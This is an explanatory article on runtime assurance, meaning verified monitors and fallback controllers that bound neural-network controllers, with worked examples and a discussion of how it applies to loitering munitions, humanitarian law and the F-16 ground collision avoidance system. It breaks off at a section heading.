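# Runtime assurance and verified fallbacks for weapons with learned components

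## What is runtime assurance, and why would a weapon need it?

Runtime assurance is a way of building machines that contain software nobody can prove safe in advance. Engineers keep that software because it does its job better than anything simpler would, and they add two small programs that they can prove safe. A monitor checks whether the running machine is about to break a stated limit, and if it is, a fallback controller takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists applications in road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft and spacecraft.

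Runtime assurance matters for weapons because some now contain learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data. The component is usually a neural network, and a weapon may use it to navigate, recognise objects or choose what to attack. A designer who cannot prove how the component will behave can still try to prove that the weapon will stay inside a boundary, attack only within an agreed area and period, or never strike a listed hospital.

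### Why learned components escape the ordinary checks

Developers of ordinary flight software follow a process that makes unexpected behavior unlikely. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, they write requirements, derive tests from them and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches is suspect because it may do something the requirements don't call for. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describes the aim as showing that software implements its requirements and nothing else.

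This procedure does not work for neural networks. Their code is mostly multiplications and additions, and it looks much the same whatever the network does. The network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot trace any one of them to a requirement. Measuring code coverage does not help either, because a single input may run nearly every line, so engineers learn almost nothing from a near-perfect score.

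Testing on sample inputs is useful, but it covers only the conditions in the sample. Cofer's team trained a network to locate the centreline of a runway or taxiway from camera images, deliberately using only pictures taken in the morning. They then ran it at four in the afternoon to provoke unsafe behaviour. A test programme confined to mornings could have missed the fault. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call failures like this long-tail faults and regard them as inevitable in machine learning. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that a good benchmark score describes a model and does not show whether the whole machine will keep to its limits or fail safely when conditions change.

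No practical amount of testing can show that a system is as reliable as aviation demands. Hobbs and colleagues give the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure in commercial aviation as one per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 114 years to log a billion hours.

### Why a small monitor is easier to prove

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, or a model of a machine, has a stated property in every case the proof covers, whereas testing tries only some cases. The result is reliable provided that the model and its assumptions are right. Proofs quickly become harder to find as programs get larger.

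Lui Sha, the University of Illinois computer scientist who developed the Simplex architecture, uses a sorting problem to explain how a system can use software that engineers cannot prove correct. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that is short enough to prove correct and a fast one that is too complicated to prove. In the design Sha describes in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the fast program runs inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A simple check then reads through the result once to confirm the order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final output is therefore correct whatever the fast program contains.

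Runtime assurance depends on the safety mechanism being easier to verify than the controller it guards. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this is generally the case because the proof can ignore how well the machine performs its task. The proof also does not get harder as the controller grows, and it does not need repeating after the controller is retrained. A boundary monitor works on position, speed and a map, whereas a network that recognises vehicles works on images. Even at 100 by 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are more than 10<sup>24,000</sup> possible images. Nobody can define mathematically which of them show a tank, so there is no exact statement to prove about the network.

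Monitors and backups are not always easier to verify than the learned component, and Cofer himself asks whether engineers can define ones that are. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft on when a safety case still holds after the learned part is replaced, argues that a widely used way of certifying these systems violates the conditions for this. A designer therefore has to show that those conditions are met before retraining the learned part without a new proof.

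### The parts, on a taxiing aircraft

The Collins demonstration involves no weapons, but it has all the parts of a runtime assurance design. The advanced controller is the high-performing, unverified part. In this case, it is the network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, together with the steering that follows that estimate. The engineers also set a hard constraint, which is a limit the system must never break, whatever the learned component outputs. Here, the constraint is that the aircraft must stay on the runway or taxiway. A system's envelope is all the behaviour that its hard constraints jointly allow.

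The monitor estimates the same distance by conventional means. It uses satellite positioning by default, switches to an edge-detecting vision program if the satellite signal is missing or less accurate, and relies on inertial sensors when both are unavailable. It then uses the estimate to predict where the aircraft would come to rest if it braked now. When the predicted position is too close to the edge, a contingency manager commands the aircraft to slow down or halt. This braking is the fallback controller. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary halts. A stationary aircraft on the pavement is in a safe state, meaning one that a system can enter and stay in without causing the harm the envelope is meant to prevent.

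With the monitor in place, the network trained on morning data still made mistakes in the afternoon, but the monitor intervened before they could take the aircraft off the pavement. The engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that selects the best estimate and commands the braking. They produced a proof that this software is correct, but did not prove anything about the network.

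Predicting the stopping point matters because a machine can be inside its envelope and already unable to avoid leaving it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but cannot brake in time. The states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system inside the envelope form the recoverable set, and the monitor has to act before the system leaves that set.

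At that moment, the Simplex architecture hands control to the fallback controller outright, while other designs leave the advanced controller in charge and adjust its command only as much as safety requires. Sha's best-known civilian example of Simplex is the Boeing 777. Its complex normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can stabilise.

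### A loitering weapon from launch to impact

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, detects a target with its sensors, then flies into it and explodes. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, found that manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as needing an operator to approve each strike, who can also abort it if conditions change. The Israeli Harpy, built to attack air defences, is the exception usually cited. Analysts widely regard it as able to attack on sensor data alone once activated, although it is unclear whether any force has used it that way.

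Learned components were still rare in these weapons when Bode and Watts catalogued them. They found references to artificial intelligence in two of 24 systems, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. The move since then has been toward more autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. In October 2026 the US Army issued guidance to speed the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

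In a hypothetical loitering weapon, a learned component steers the search and selects the target, with no operator on the link. A monitor's easiest and safest work comes before launch, when it can check that the weapon has a good position fix and has loaded the boundary, the time window and the list of protected places, and block the launch if any check fails. If a rocket motor boosts the weapon into the air, there may then be a short period when no software can steer it. Yanushevsky explains in *Testing Guidance Laws Performance* that the launch phase of a guided missile is usually uncontrolled.

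In transit, the monitor compares the weapon's position and speed with the permitted route and can turn the weapon back well before it reaches a boundary. It can do the same during the search, but it must also account for time and battery charge. A weapon with too little charge to reach a disposal point has lost one of its fallbacks, even if it is still in the middle of its permitted area.

Target selection is the last point at which the monitor can easily stop an attack. When the learned component proposes an object as a target, the monitor can compare the object's coordinates with the permitted area and the protected places before the weapon arms its warhead or starts to dive. If the monitor rejects the object, the weapon loses one possible target and nothing else. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the same arrangement for command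 software, where a checker blocks any model output that breaks a written rule before it becomes an action.

Once the attack begins, the time left to intervene is short. Yanushevsky says a missile's homing phase starts anywhere from tens of seconds to a few seconds before it meets its target. Suppose the monitor must shift the point of impact 100 metres sideways to spare a building. A constant sideways acceleration *a* held for *t* seconds moves the weapon ½*at*² metres. With ten seconds left, the weapon needs a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. With three seconds left it needs more than twice gravity, and with one second left about twenty times, which is far beyond what a small propeller-driven aircraft can manage. A monitor might still stop the warhead from detonating, but the airframe will hit something.

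This timing is a problem for the designer because a camera's view of the target is usually clearest in the final dive. The best evidence that the weapon has picked the wrong object may therefore arrive when the monitor is least able to act on it.

### Limits on movement, on the use of force and on targets

The limits that a monitor might enforce on such a weapon require different measurements. A limit on movement restricts where the vehicle may be, usually with a geofence, a boundary in space that the vehicle must stay inside or outside. To check it, the monitor needs the vehicle's position and velocity, and a map.

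A limit on the use of force defines where and when the weapon may attack, usually as an engagement zone with a set area and period. A weapon may be allowed to fly over a town but not to attack there, so the monitor must control arming and the start of an attack as well as flight. US policy already contains a limit of this kind. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for measures that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. The directive is under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

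A limit on targets restricts what the weapon may attack. It can be a no-strike list, which is a register of protected places and objects that forces must not attack without special authority, or a restriction to certain types of military equipment. A monitor can check a fixed building by its coordinates. A moving ambulance has no fixed coordinates, and telling it from a troop carrier takes perception, the task for which designers use learned components. A monitor that relies on the learned component's label inherits its errors. Bansal and colleagues write that runtime assurance designs typically forbid monitors to use learned outputs for this reason, and they derive conditions under which a monitor can use them and keep its guarantee.

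Engineering research on runtime assurance is strongest on movement. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that related work concentrates on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and gives less attention to whether commands respect the mission's wider limits, such as avoiding restricted regions. A weapon needs those wider limits most. Bode and Watts want states to control the duration, area and target types of loitering munitions. They also want a ban on machine learning in the munitions' targeting functions, because it may make individual strikes harder to predict and explain. A geofence could limit where a munition strikes, but even a perfect one would not resolve that concern.

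### The legal standard

Any such weapon must comply with international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the relevant rules from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful.

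Legal review is a state's examination of whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol requires its parties to conduct these reviews. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that the United States is not a party but conducts its own. It also reports that many authors say existing autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, though forces may well use them unlawfully in some circumstances. Reviewers and commanders must therefore be able to foresee a weapon's effects well enough to apply the law to them.

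States have not agreed on how much foreseeability is enough. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on the subject and left open whether it would bind them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross urged them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether a weapon with a proved boundary and an unproved target recogniser would count as unpredictable. Its operators can say where it will not go and when it will not attack, but they cannot say with the same confidence what it will strike.

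## How does the monitor decide when to take over?

The monitor must take over before the weapon crosses its boundary, but not so early that the learned component is rarely in control. Engineers therefore need an exact rule for when to switch. The best-known rule comes from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

### Running a command that nobody can judge

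In Sha's sorting example, a short program confirms that a list is in order before anyone uses it. Steering commands rarely allow such a check, because whether a ten-degree left turn is correct depends on what is in front of the machine and what happens next.

Sha argues that the monitor only has to predict what state the advanced controller's command would leave the machine in, and check whether the fallback controller could still recover from there. If it could, the monitor lets the command through, whether or not the command is correct. If there is any doubt, the monitor rejects it. Sha compares the advanced controller to a hospital patient with a button that releases more morphine. Nobody can verify how a patient in severe pain will use the button, so the pump must be safe however often the patient presses it.

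The fallback controller has to be simple, so a second complicated program won't do. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's seminar slides on Sha's 2001 article, explains Sha's reasoning. Sha assumes that a program becomes less reliable with more complexity and more reliable with more development effort. In his model, the chance that a program works is *e*<sup>−*C*/*E*</sup>, where *C* is complexity and *E* is effort. With a complexity of 1 and an effort of 10, a team produces a program that works about 90% of the time. If the team instead splits into three to write three versions that vote, each version works only 74% of the time. The majority is then right about 83% of the time, even on the generous assumption that the versions fail independently. Sha concludes that developers should spend their effort on one small core that they can get right.

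### Recoverable states and the proof by induction

The recoverable set is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the machine inside the envelope. It depends on that controller as well as on the envelope's limits. A car heading toward a wall has a larger recoverable set if its brakes are good than if they are worn. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set that any controller could achieve with the machine's actual engines, brakes and control surfaces. The set that a designer can prove for a given fallback controller is often smaller.

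Once engineers have a recoverable set, the guarantee follows by induction, the form of proof that establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next:

1. The machine starts inside the recoverable set.
2. At each check, the monitor considers every state that the machine could reach before the next check if the advanced controller stayed in charge. If all of them are inside the set, the advanced controller keeps control, and the machine is still inside the set at the next check.
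3. If any of them is outside, the fallback controller takes over immediately. The machine is inside the set at that moment, and the fallback controller can keep it there.

If the machine is recoverable at one check, it will be recoverable at the next whichever branch the monitor takes, and so at every later check. This holds however the advanced controller chooses its commands, so a neural network can fill that role.

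NASA researchers have checked a general version of this argument with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. To apply the framework in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, engineers must still prove three things about their particular drone. The drone must start in a safe state that either passes the monitor's test or allows a safe handover. The advanced controller must be unable to break the limit between two checks, or to leave the drone in a state that both fails the monitor's test and makes a handover unsafe. The fallback controller, starting from any handover state, must keep the drone safe for as long as it runs.

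The induction also assumes that the monitor and the fallback controller actually run. Sha separately requires that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the verified software, and that the verified software meets its deadlines. A network that freezes a computer it shares with the monitor could stop the monitor too.

### A vehicle approaching a boundary

For example, a vehicle might be heading straight for a boundary at *v* = 30 m/s. The fallback controller can brake at *b* = 5 m/s². A bad command from the advanced controller could accelerate the vehicle at up to *a* = 3 m/s². The monitor checks the vehicle every *τ* = 0.1 seconds.

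If the brakes came on at once, the vehicle would need *v*²/2*b*, or 90 metres, to stop. The monitor can't wait for the 90-metre mark, because the advanced controller has a tenth of a second between checks in which to make matters worse. In that time the vehicle could travel *vτ* + ½*aτ*² = 3.015 metres and speed up to 30.3 m/s. Stopping from 30.3 m/s takes 91.81 metres. The monitor must therefore take over unless the remaining distance is at least

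*D* = *vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)²/2*b* = 3.015 + 91.809 ≈ 94.8 metres,

or about 95 metres.

Suppose a check finds the vehicle exactly 94.8 metres from the boundary, and the monitor lets the advanced controller continue. In the worst case, the controller accelerates as hard as it can, and at the next check the vehicle is 91.8 metres from the boundary, moving at 30.3 m/s. The monitor then takes over, and the vehicle stops on the boundary. If the advanced controller had held its speed instead, the monitor would still have taken over at that check, and the vehicle would have stopped about 1.8 metres short, because the monitor allows for the worst-case acceleration whether or not it happens.

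The same formula shows what slower checks and weaker brakes cost at 30 m/s:

| Time between checks | Braking | Takeover distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 5 m/s² | 90.5 m |
| 0.1 s | 5 m/s² | 94.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 114.6 m |
| 1 s | 5 m/s² | 140.4 m |
| 0.1 s | 2.5 m/s² | 186.6 m |

Checking ten times as often shortens the takeover distance by only about four metres, while halving the braking force lengthens it by 92. Speed matters even more. At 60 m/s, with the original brakes and checks, the takeover distance is about 370 metres. A delay between takeover and braking has the same effect as a longer gap between checks, so running the monitor every tenth of a second helps little if the brakes take a second to respond. A real monitor would also need margins for position error and, on a weapon, for the reach of the warhead.

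A designer can shorten the distance by having the monitor calculate from the proposed command instead of the worst possible one. If the command is to hold speed, the vehicle will travel 3 metres in the next interval and need 90 to stop, so the monitor can wait until 93 metres remain before taking over. This works only if the vehicle reliably does what the command specifies.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a different fallback manoeuvre, but designers find the takeover distance in the same way. Slagel and colleagues consider two drones flying toward each other, where the fallback controller moves one of them sideways. If the required clearance is 50 metres, the sideways acceleration is 2 m/s² and each drone has a top speed of 20 m/s, the sidestep takes about 7.1 seconds, during which the drones can get 283 metres closer. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, their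 formula has it take over when the drones are about 337 metres apart. Most of that distance is needed because the manoeuvre is slow, as braking was for the vehicle.

### Handing control back

The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the advanced controller. If it uses the same threshold for taking over and handing back, control can switch rapidly back and forth. Suppose the vehicle is 94 metres from the boundary when the fallback controller starts to brake. A little over a second later, it has slowed to 24.5 m/s with 64 metres left, which is just enough distance for the rule to allow the advanced controller back. If the advanced controller is still faulty, it accelerates, and the monitor takes over again at the next check. The vehicle never crosses the boundary, but it lurches toward it in short bursts.

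Designers avoid this by returning control to the advanced controller only after the machine is well inside the recoverable set. For designs that return control, Slagel and colleagues require a fourth proof that whenever the fallback controller hands back control, the machine is in a state where the monitor would have allowed the advanced controller to act.

Early Simplex designs generally left the fallback controller in charge once it had taken over. A variant called Neural Simplex returns control to the neural network and retrains it on the situations that led to the takeover, so that it proposes fewer unsafe actions later. Retraining leaves the safety guarantee intact, but it can change everything the network does inside the envelope. If a weapon's target recogniser retrained itself in the field, its earlier test results would be for a different network.

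### Finding the recoverable set of a complicated machine

One line of algebra gives the vehicle's recoverable set because the vehicle moves in a straight line and has one control. An aircraft's recoverable set is harder to calculate because its position, speed, heading, bank angle and other variables all affect one another. The main variants of Simplex handle this complexity in different ways, and each changes what has to be proved.

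Sha's original method uses a Lyapunov function, which behaves like the height of a marble in a bowl. The function is lowest at the state where the fallback controller tries to settle the machine, and it falls continuously while that controller is in charge. A machine that starts inside a contour of the function therefore stays inside it, just as a marble that only rolls downhill cannot climb above its starting height. The designer has to prove that the function falls everywhere inside a chosen contour and that the whole contour lies within the limits. The monitor then needs little computation, because it only evaluates one formula and compares the result with a fixed number.

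The usual contour is an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Foo explains that Sha's method searches for the largest ellipse that fits inside the limits. Standard software can find this ellipse when the limits are straight lines and the equations of motion are linear. But an ellipse rarely fills the available space. The vehicle's true recoverable set has a curved edge, where the distance equals *v*²/2*b*, and an ellipse drawn inside that edge leaves out many states from which the vehicle could easily stop, so the monitor takes over needlessly in those states. Foo also notes that some plants, such as those in chemical processing, have no precise model, so engineers may have to map the region by experiment. The resulting map is evidence about the states they tested, but it is not a proof.

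In online reachability, the monitor calculates while the machine is operating. It starts from the machine's present state and works out every state the machine could reach over the next few seconds, allowing for disturbances such as wind. If any of those states breaks a limit or cannot be recovered from, the fallback controller takes over. This avoids many needless takeovers because the monitor considers only the current situation and does not need one answer that covers every situation the machine might meet. The designer must prove that the calculated set includes every state the machine could reach, and that the calculation always finishes on time.

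*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty with this approach. The true set of future states usually has a curved, awkward shape, so the program encloses it in a simpler one. The simpler shape contains some states the machine could never reach, and the program carries them into the next step and encloses them again. After enough steps, the monitor may predict a violation that could not happen. Tighter shapes reduce the problem but take longer to compute, and a small onboard computer may not finish before the next check.

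#### Checking the fallback plan in flight

Black-Box Simplex removes the need to verify the fallback controller in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that a machine can stay safe even if both of its controllers are unreliable, provided the monitor always has a checked plan in reserve.

At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The fallback controller then builds a plan that begins with that command and ends in something the machine can do indefinitely. For the vehicle, the plan might be to carry out the proposed acceleration for a tenth of a second, then brake until it stops, then stay still. The monitor simulates the plan, or uses online reachability if the machine's motion is uncertain. If the plan stays within the limits, the monitor stores it and carries out the first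 command. If the plan fails the test or the calculation runs out of time, the monitor carries out the next command from the stored plan.

The induction is now over plans. The machine starts with a safe plan, the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after the machine carries out its first command. The machine therefore always has a safe plan, so a late calculation reduces performance but not safety. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of online reachability.

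Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on fifteen simulated F-16s that flew across a circle and used neural networks to avoid collisions. When the networks flew the aircraft on their own, two planes collided. With the monitor, all fifteen stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and formed a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

The proof still requires a correct monitor, an accurate model of the machine, a safe first plan and a final command that the machine can repeat forever. A stopped car can stay stopped indefinitely, but an aircraft can fly in circles only until its fuel or battery runs out.

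A monitor that rejected every new plan would satisfy the safety theorem, but it would never let the advanced controller act. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, on what they call transparency. The advanced controller never loses control if every command it issues is recoverable, the fallback controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real planners and monitors fall short of these conditions, which causes needless takeovers.

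### Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

The designs described so far switch entirely from one controller to another. A safety filter adjusts the command instead. Hobbs and colleagues describe the aim of any runtime assurance mechanism as keeping the machine safe first, then following the command it received as closely as safety allows. A filter can follow that command more closely than a switch does.

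The usual tool is a control barrier function, which measures how much safety margin the machine has left. The function, *h*, is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that every command must meet:

*dh*/*dt* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

Here *dh*/*dt* is the rate at which the margin changes, and *α* is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and grows as *h* grows. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but the maximum rate falls as it gets smaller. At the edge of the set, *α*(*h*) is zero, so the margin may not shrink any further. Earlier versions of the condition did not let the margin shrink anywhere in the set, which would have kept a vehicle from approaching the edge. Ames and colleagues also showed that the newer condition is no stricter than it has to be. If any controller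 can keep the machine inside a closed and bounded set with a smooth edge, then *h* satisfies the condition for some choice of *α*.

The vehicle's margin is the distance left minus the stopping distance, so *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*. If the vehicle accelerates at *u*, the margin falls at a rate of *v*(1 + *u*/*b*). Under full braking, *u* equals −*b* and the margin stays constant, so the filter always has at least one command that satisfies the condition. For any machine, a designer has to prove that some available command meets the condition in every state. Plain distance to the boundary would have been a poor choice for *h*, because a command changes the vehicle's speed before its position.

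The function *α* determines how early the filter intervenes. The simplest choice is a constant times the margin, *γh*. With *γ* = 1 per second, a vehicle at 30 m/s may accelerate at 3 m/s² until it is 138 metres from the boundary. At 120 metres it may hold its speed but not increase it, and at 105 metres it must brake at half strength. With *γ* = 10, the filter allows the full acceleration until 94.8 metres, almost exactly where the switching monitor took over, and then requires hard braking soon afterwards. A smaller *γ* therefore makes the corrections earlier and gentler. These figures assume that the filter corrects the command continuously, and one that acts every tenth of a second needs some extra margin.

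For a vehicle with one control, the filter caps the acceleration. A machine with several controls can satisfy the condition in many ways, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command nearest to the proposed one. Ames and colleagues give a ready-made formula for a machine with a single safety limit and unlimited actuators. Real brakes and control surfaces have limits, which make it much harder to find a valid *h*. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) accounts for these limits from the start by allowing only commands from a bounded set. Jäger and colleagues still describe constructing barrier functions for complicated machines with limited controls as an open problem.

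Near the edge of the safe set, small disturbances can turn a filter's correction on and off many times a second, which wears out the actuators. The filter's optimisation may also have no solution when several limits conflict, or may take too long to solve. Blending the two controllers by taking a weighted average of their commands can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. If one controller steers left around a tower and the other steers right, the average can steer the weapon into it.

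A filter has an advantage when noise or a modelling error has already pushed a machine out of the safe set. Ames and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, the filter steers the machine back toward that set. This is useful for a geofence, where a brief excursion may do no harm, but not for a warhead's detonation, which can't be reversed.

For weapons, the choice between switching and filtering also depends on what a bad command implies about the network and whether the command can be slightly corrected. A network that keeps steering toward a forbidden area may be malfunctioning in other ways. A switch takes control away from the network, at least for a while, whereas a filter corrects its course but lets it keep choosing targets. Some commands have no slightly corrected version, such as the command to arm a fuze, which is either armed or not. If the network picks an aim point inside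 a protected area, the nearest permitted aim point is on the edge of that area, and nobody has decided that whatever stands there is a lawful target. A filter may suit the weapon's flight path, but the monitor should block an unacceptable attack rather than adjust it.

### Enlarging the recoverable set

The monitor takes over unnecessarily in any state that the fallback controller could handle but that the designer has not proved recoverable. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to reduce the number of these states by improving both the fallback controller and the proof.

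Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design fallback controllers to have the largest possible elliptical region of recoverable states while also returning the machine to normal operation by a deadline. These aims conflict. For an inverted pendulum, a standard test problem in which a controller balances a rod upright, they found usable controllers with deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds, but with a one-second deadline the recoverable regions were too small to be useful. They used simplified linear equations and tested the controllers only in simulation, but the trade-off matters for a munition in its final dive. If the fallback controller has only a second or two to act, the monitor may have to intervene while the weapon's course still looks normal.

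Jäger and colleagues use several fallback controllers. The monitor lets the advanced controller continue as long as at least one fallback could recover the machine, so the regions each fallback can recover it from combine into a larger one. Their test machine is a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. They prove a safe region in advance for each range of path curvature, rather than one region that is safe for every bend, and the monitor uses only the regions that match the path ahead. Preparing the proof for one controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop, but the check on the robot averaged 0.03 milliseconds.

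Each arrangement was simulated a thousand times, with the robot's steering reversed for three seconds in every run. On average, the monitor took over when the robot was 0.41 metres off the path with one of the two fallback controllers, 0.39 metres with the other, and 0.44 metres with both available. The robot always stayed within its one-metre limit. Even with perfect knowledge of the robot's motion, having both controllers let the robot drift only three to five centimetres further on average before the monitor took over.

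The monitor had to look further ahead on the physical robot than in the simulations, where it had looked one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. With that setting, the real robot strayed between 5 and 11 metres from its path in the worst cases, because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. When the monitor looked ten steps ahead, each fallback controller used alone kept the robot within the one-metre limit, but the two combined broke the limit in three of 43 takeovers. At fifteen steps, every arrangement stayed within the limit in every test. The larger recoverable set needed a longer look ahead than the smaller ones, and a monitor that looks further ahead takes over sooner.

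## How well have these designs worked in practice?

The best evidence for runtime assurance comes from fighter jets with human pilots. Engineers have also tried it with learned components, but in far fewer trials, and they have rarely reported how often the monitor failed or intervened unnecessarily.

### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) keeps a fighter from hitting the ground when its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. US Air Force F-16s have carried it since late 2014. The pilot takes the place of the advanced controller, and the fallback is a short automatic manoeuvre.

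Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the software predicts the aircraft's path from its satellite position and altitude, then compares it with a digital terrain map. If a crash is likely, the software warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and returns control. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the prediction accounts for the aircraft's performance, and the manoeuvre starts at the last instant. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

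Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was still shouting at him over the radio when Auto GCAS took over. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system has three requirements, in order of priority:

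1. **Do no harm.** It must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, fight other aircraft, attack ground targets and hold close formation without interruption.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

The F-16's record comes from a system that ranks avoiding the ground last among its priorities, because a conscious pilot nearly always avoids it anyway and a system that kept taking control could cause accidents. A monitor that protects a hospital from a weapon would need a different order. Its designer would probably accept some spoiled attacks on lawful targets to ensure that the weapon never hit the hospital.

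#### Nuisance activations

Engineers call an unnecessary or badly timed takeover a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive", which means the system waits and then pulls hard. A gentler manoeuvre would have to start earlier, when the pilot may still be flying low on purpose. Test pilots also look for nuisances in flight. In June 2019 one flew an F-35C at low level through West Virginia to confirm that the software gave no false warnings near the ground.

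In their public accounts of the system, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory report how many pilots it saved, but not how often in service it took the controls from a pilot who didn't need help (a nuisance activation).

#### Counting the saves

Before the system entered service, the laboratory's test programme recorded no failures in 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights. That is a strong result, but it can't establish the reliability that civil aviation demands. A system that failed on average once in 560 pull-ups would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,670 without a failure.

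Auto GCAS has saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft, according to the latest official count, published for the Air Force Research Laboratory in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023). The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said it had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the US Navy is also going to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers.

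Whether an incident counts as a save is partly a matter of judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents in F-22s. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted one. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard the alert and recovered the aircraft before the software took over.

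In the F-22 version, the pilot sets a fixed minimum altitude, whereas the F-16 version continually adjusts its recovery altitude to the terrain. Lockheed Martin said it had too little recorded data from the F-22 software to run its usual analysis. Investigators studying a munition could have even less data, because the impact may destroy the record of what the monitor did.

A count of saves is also hard to interpret without the number of hours flown. When Colonel Pete Mapes reviewed the case for Auto GCAS in 2003, he found an earlier study unusable because it listed accidents without flying hours. Once he had the hours, he could show that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too slowly or being incapacitated. The tally of 13 pilots saved also omits flying hours, unneeded takeovers and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

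#### When the monitor loses its data

A crash off Taiwan in January 2026 shows that a monitor can depend on equipment that fails. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the pilot reported a mission computer fault that left him unable to see his flight path or altitude. The jet did not have Auto GCAS, and Taiwan's air force pressed for faster installation. But a former F-16 instructor pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the same computer, so it could not have worked if that had failed.

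Auto GCAS guards against collisions with the ground and leaves targeting decisions to the pilot. Its second requirement is partly there to let the pilot's attack go ahead. The limit it enforces is also unusually easy to define, because the ground is in the same place on every flight and avoiding it requires no judgment about whether a target is lawful.

### Learned components on aircraft

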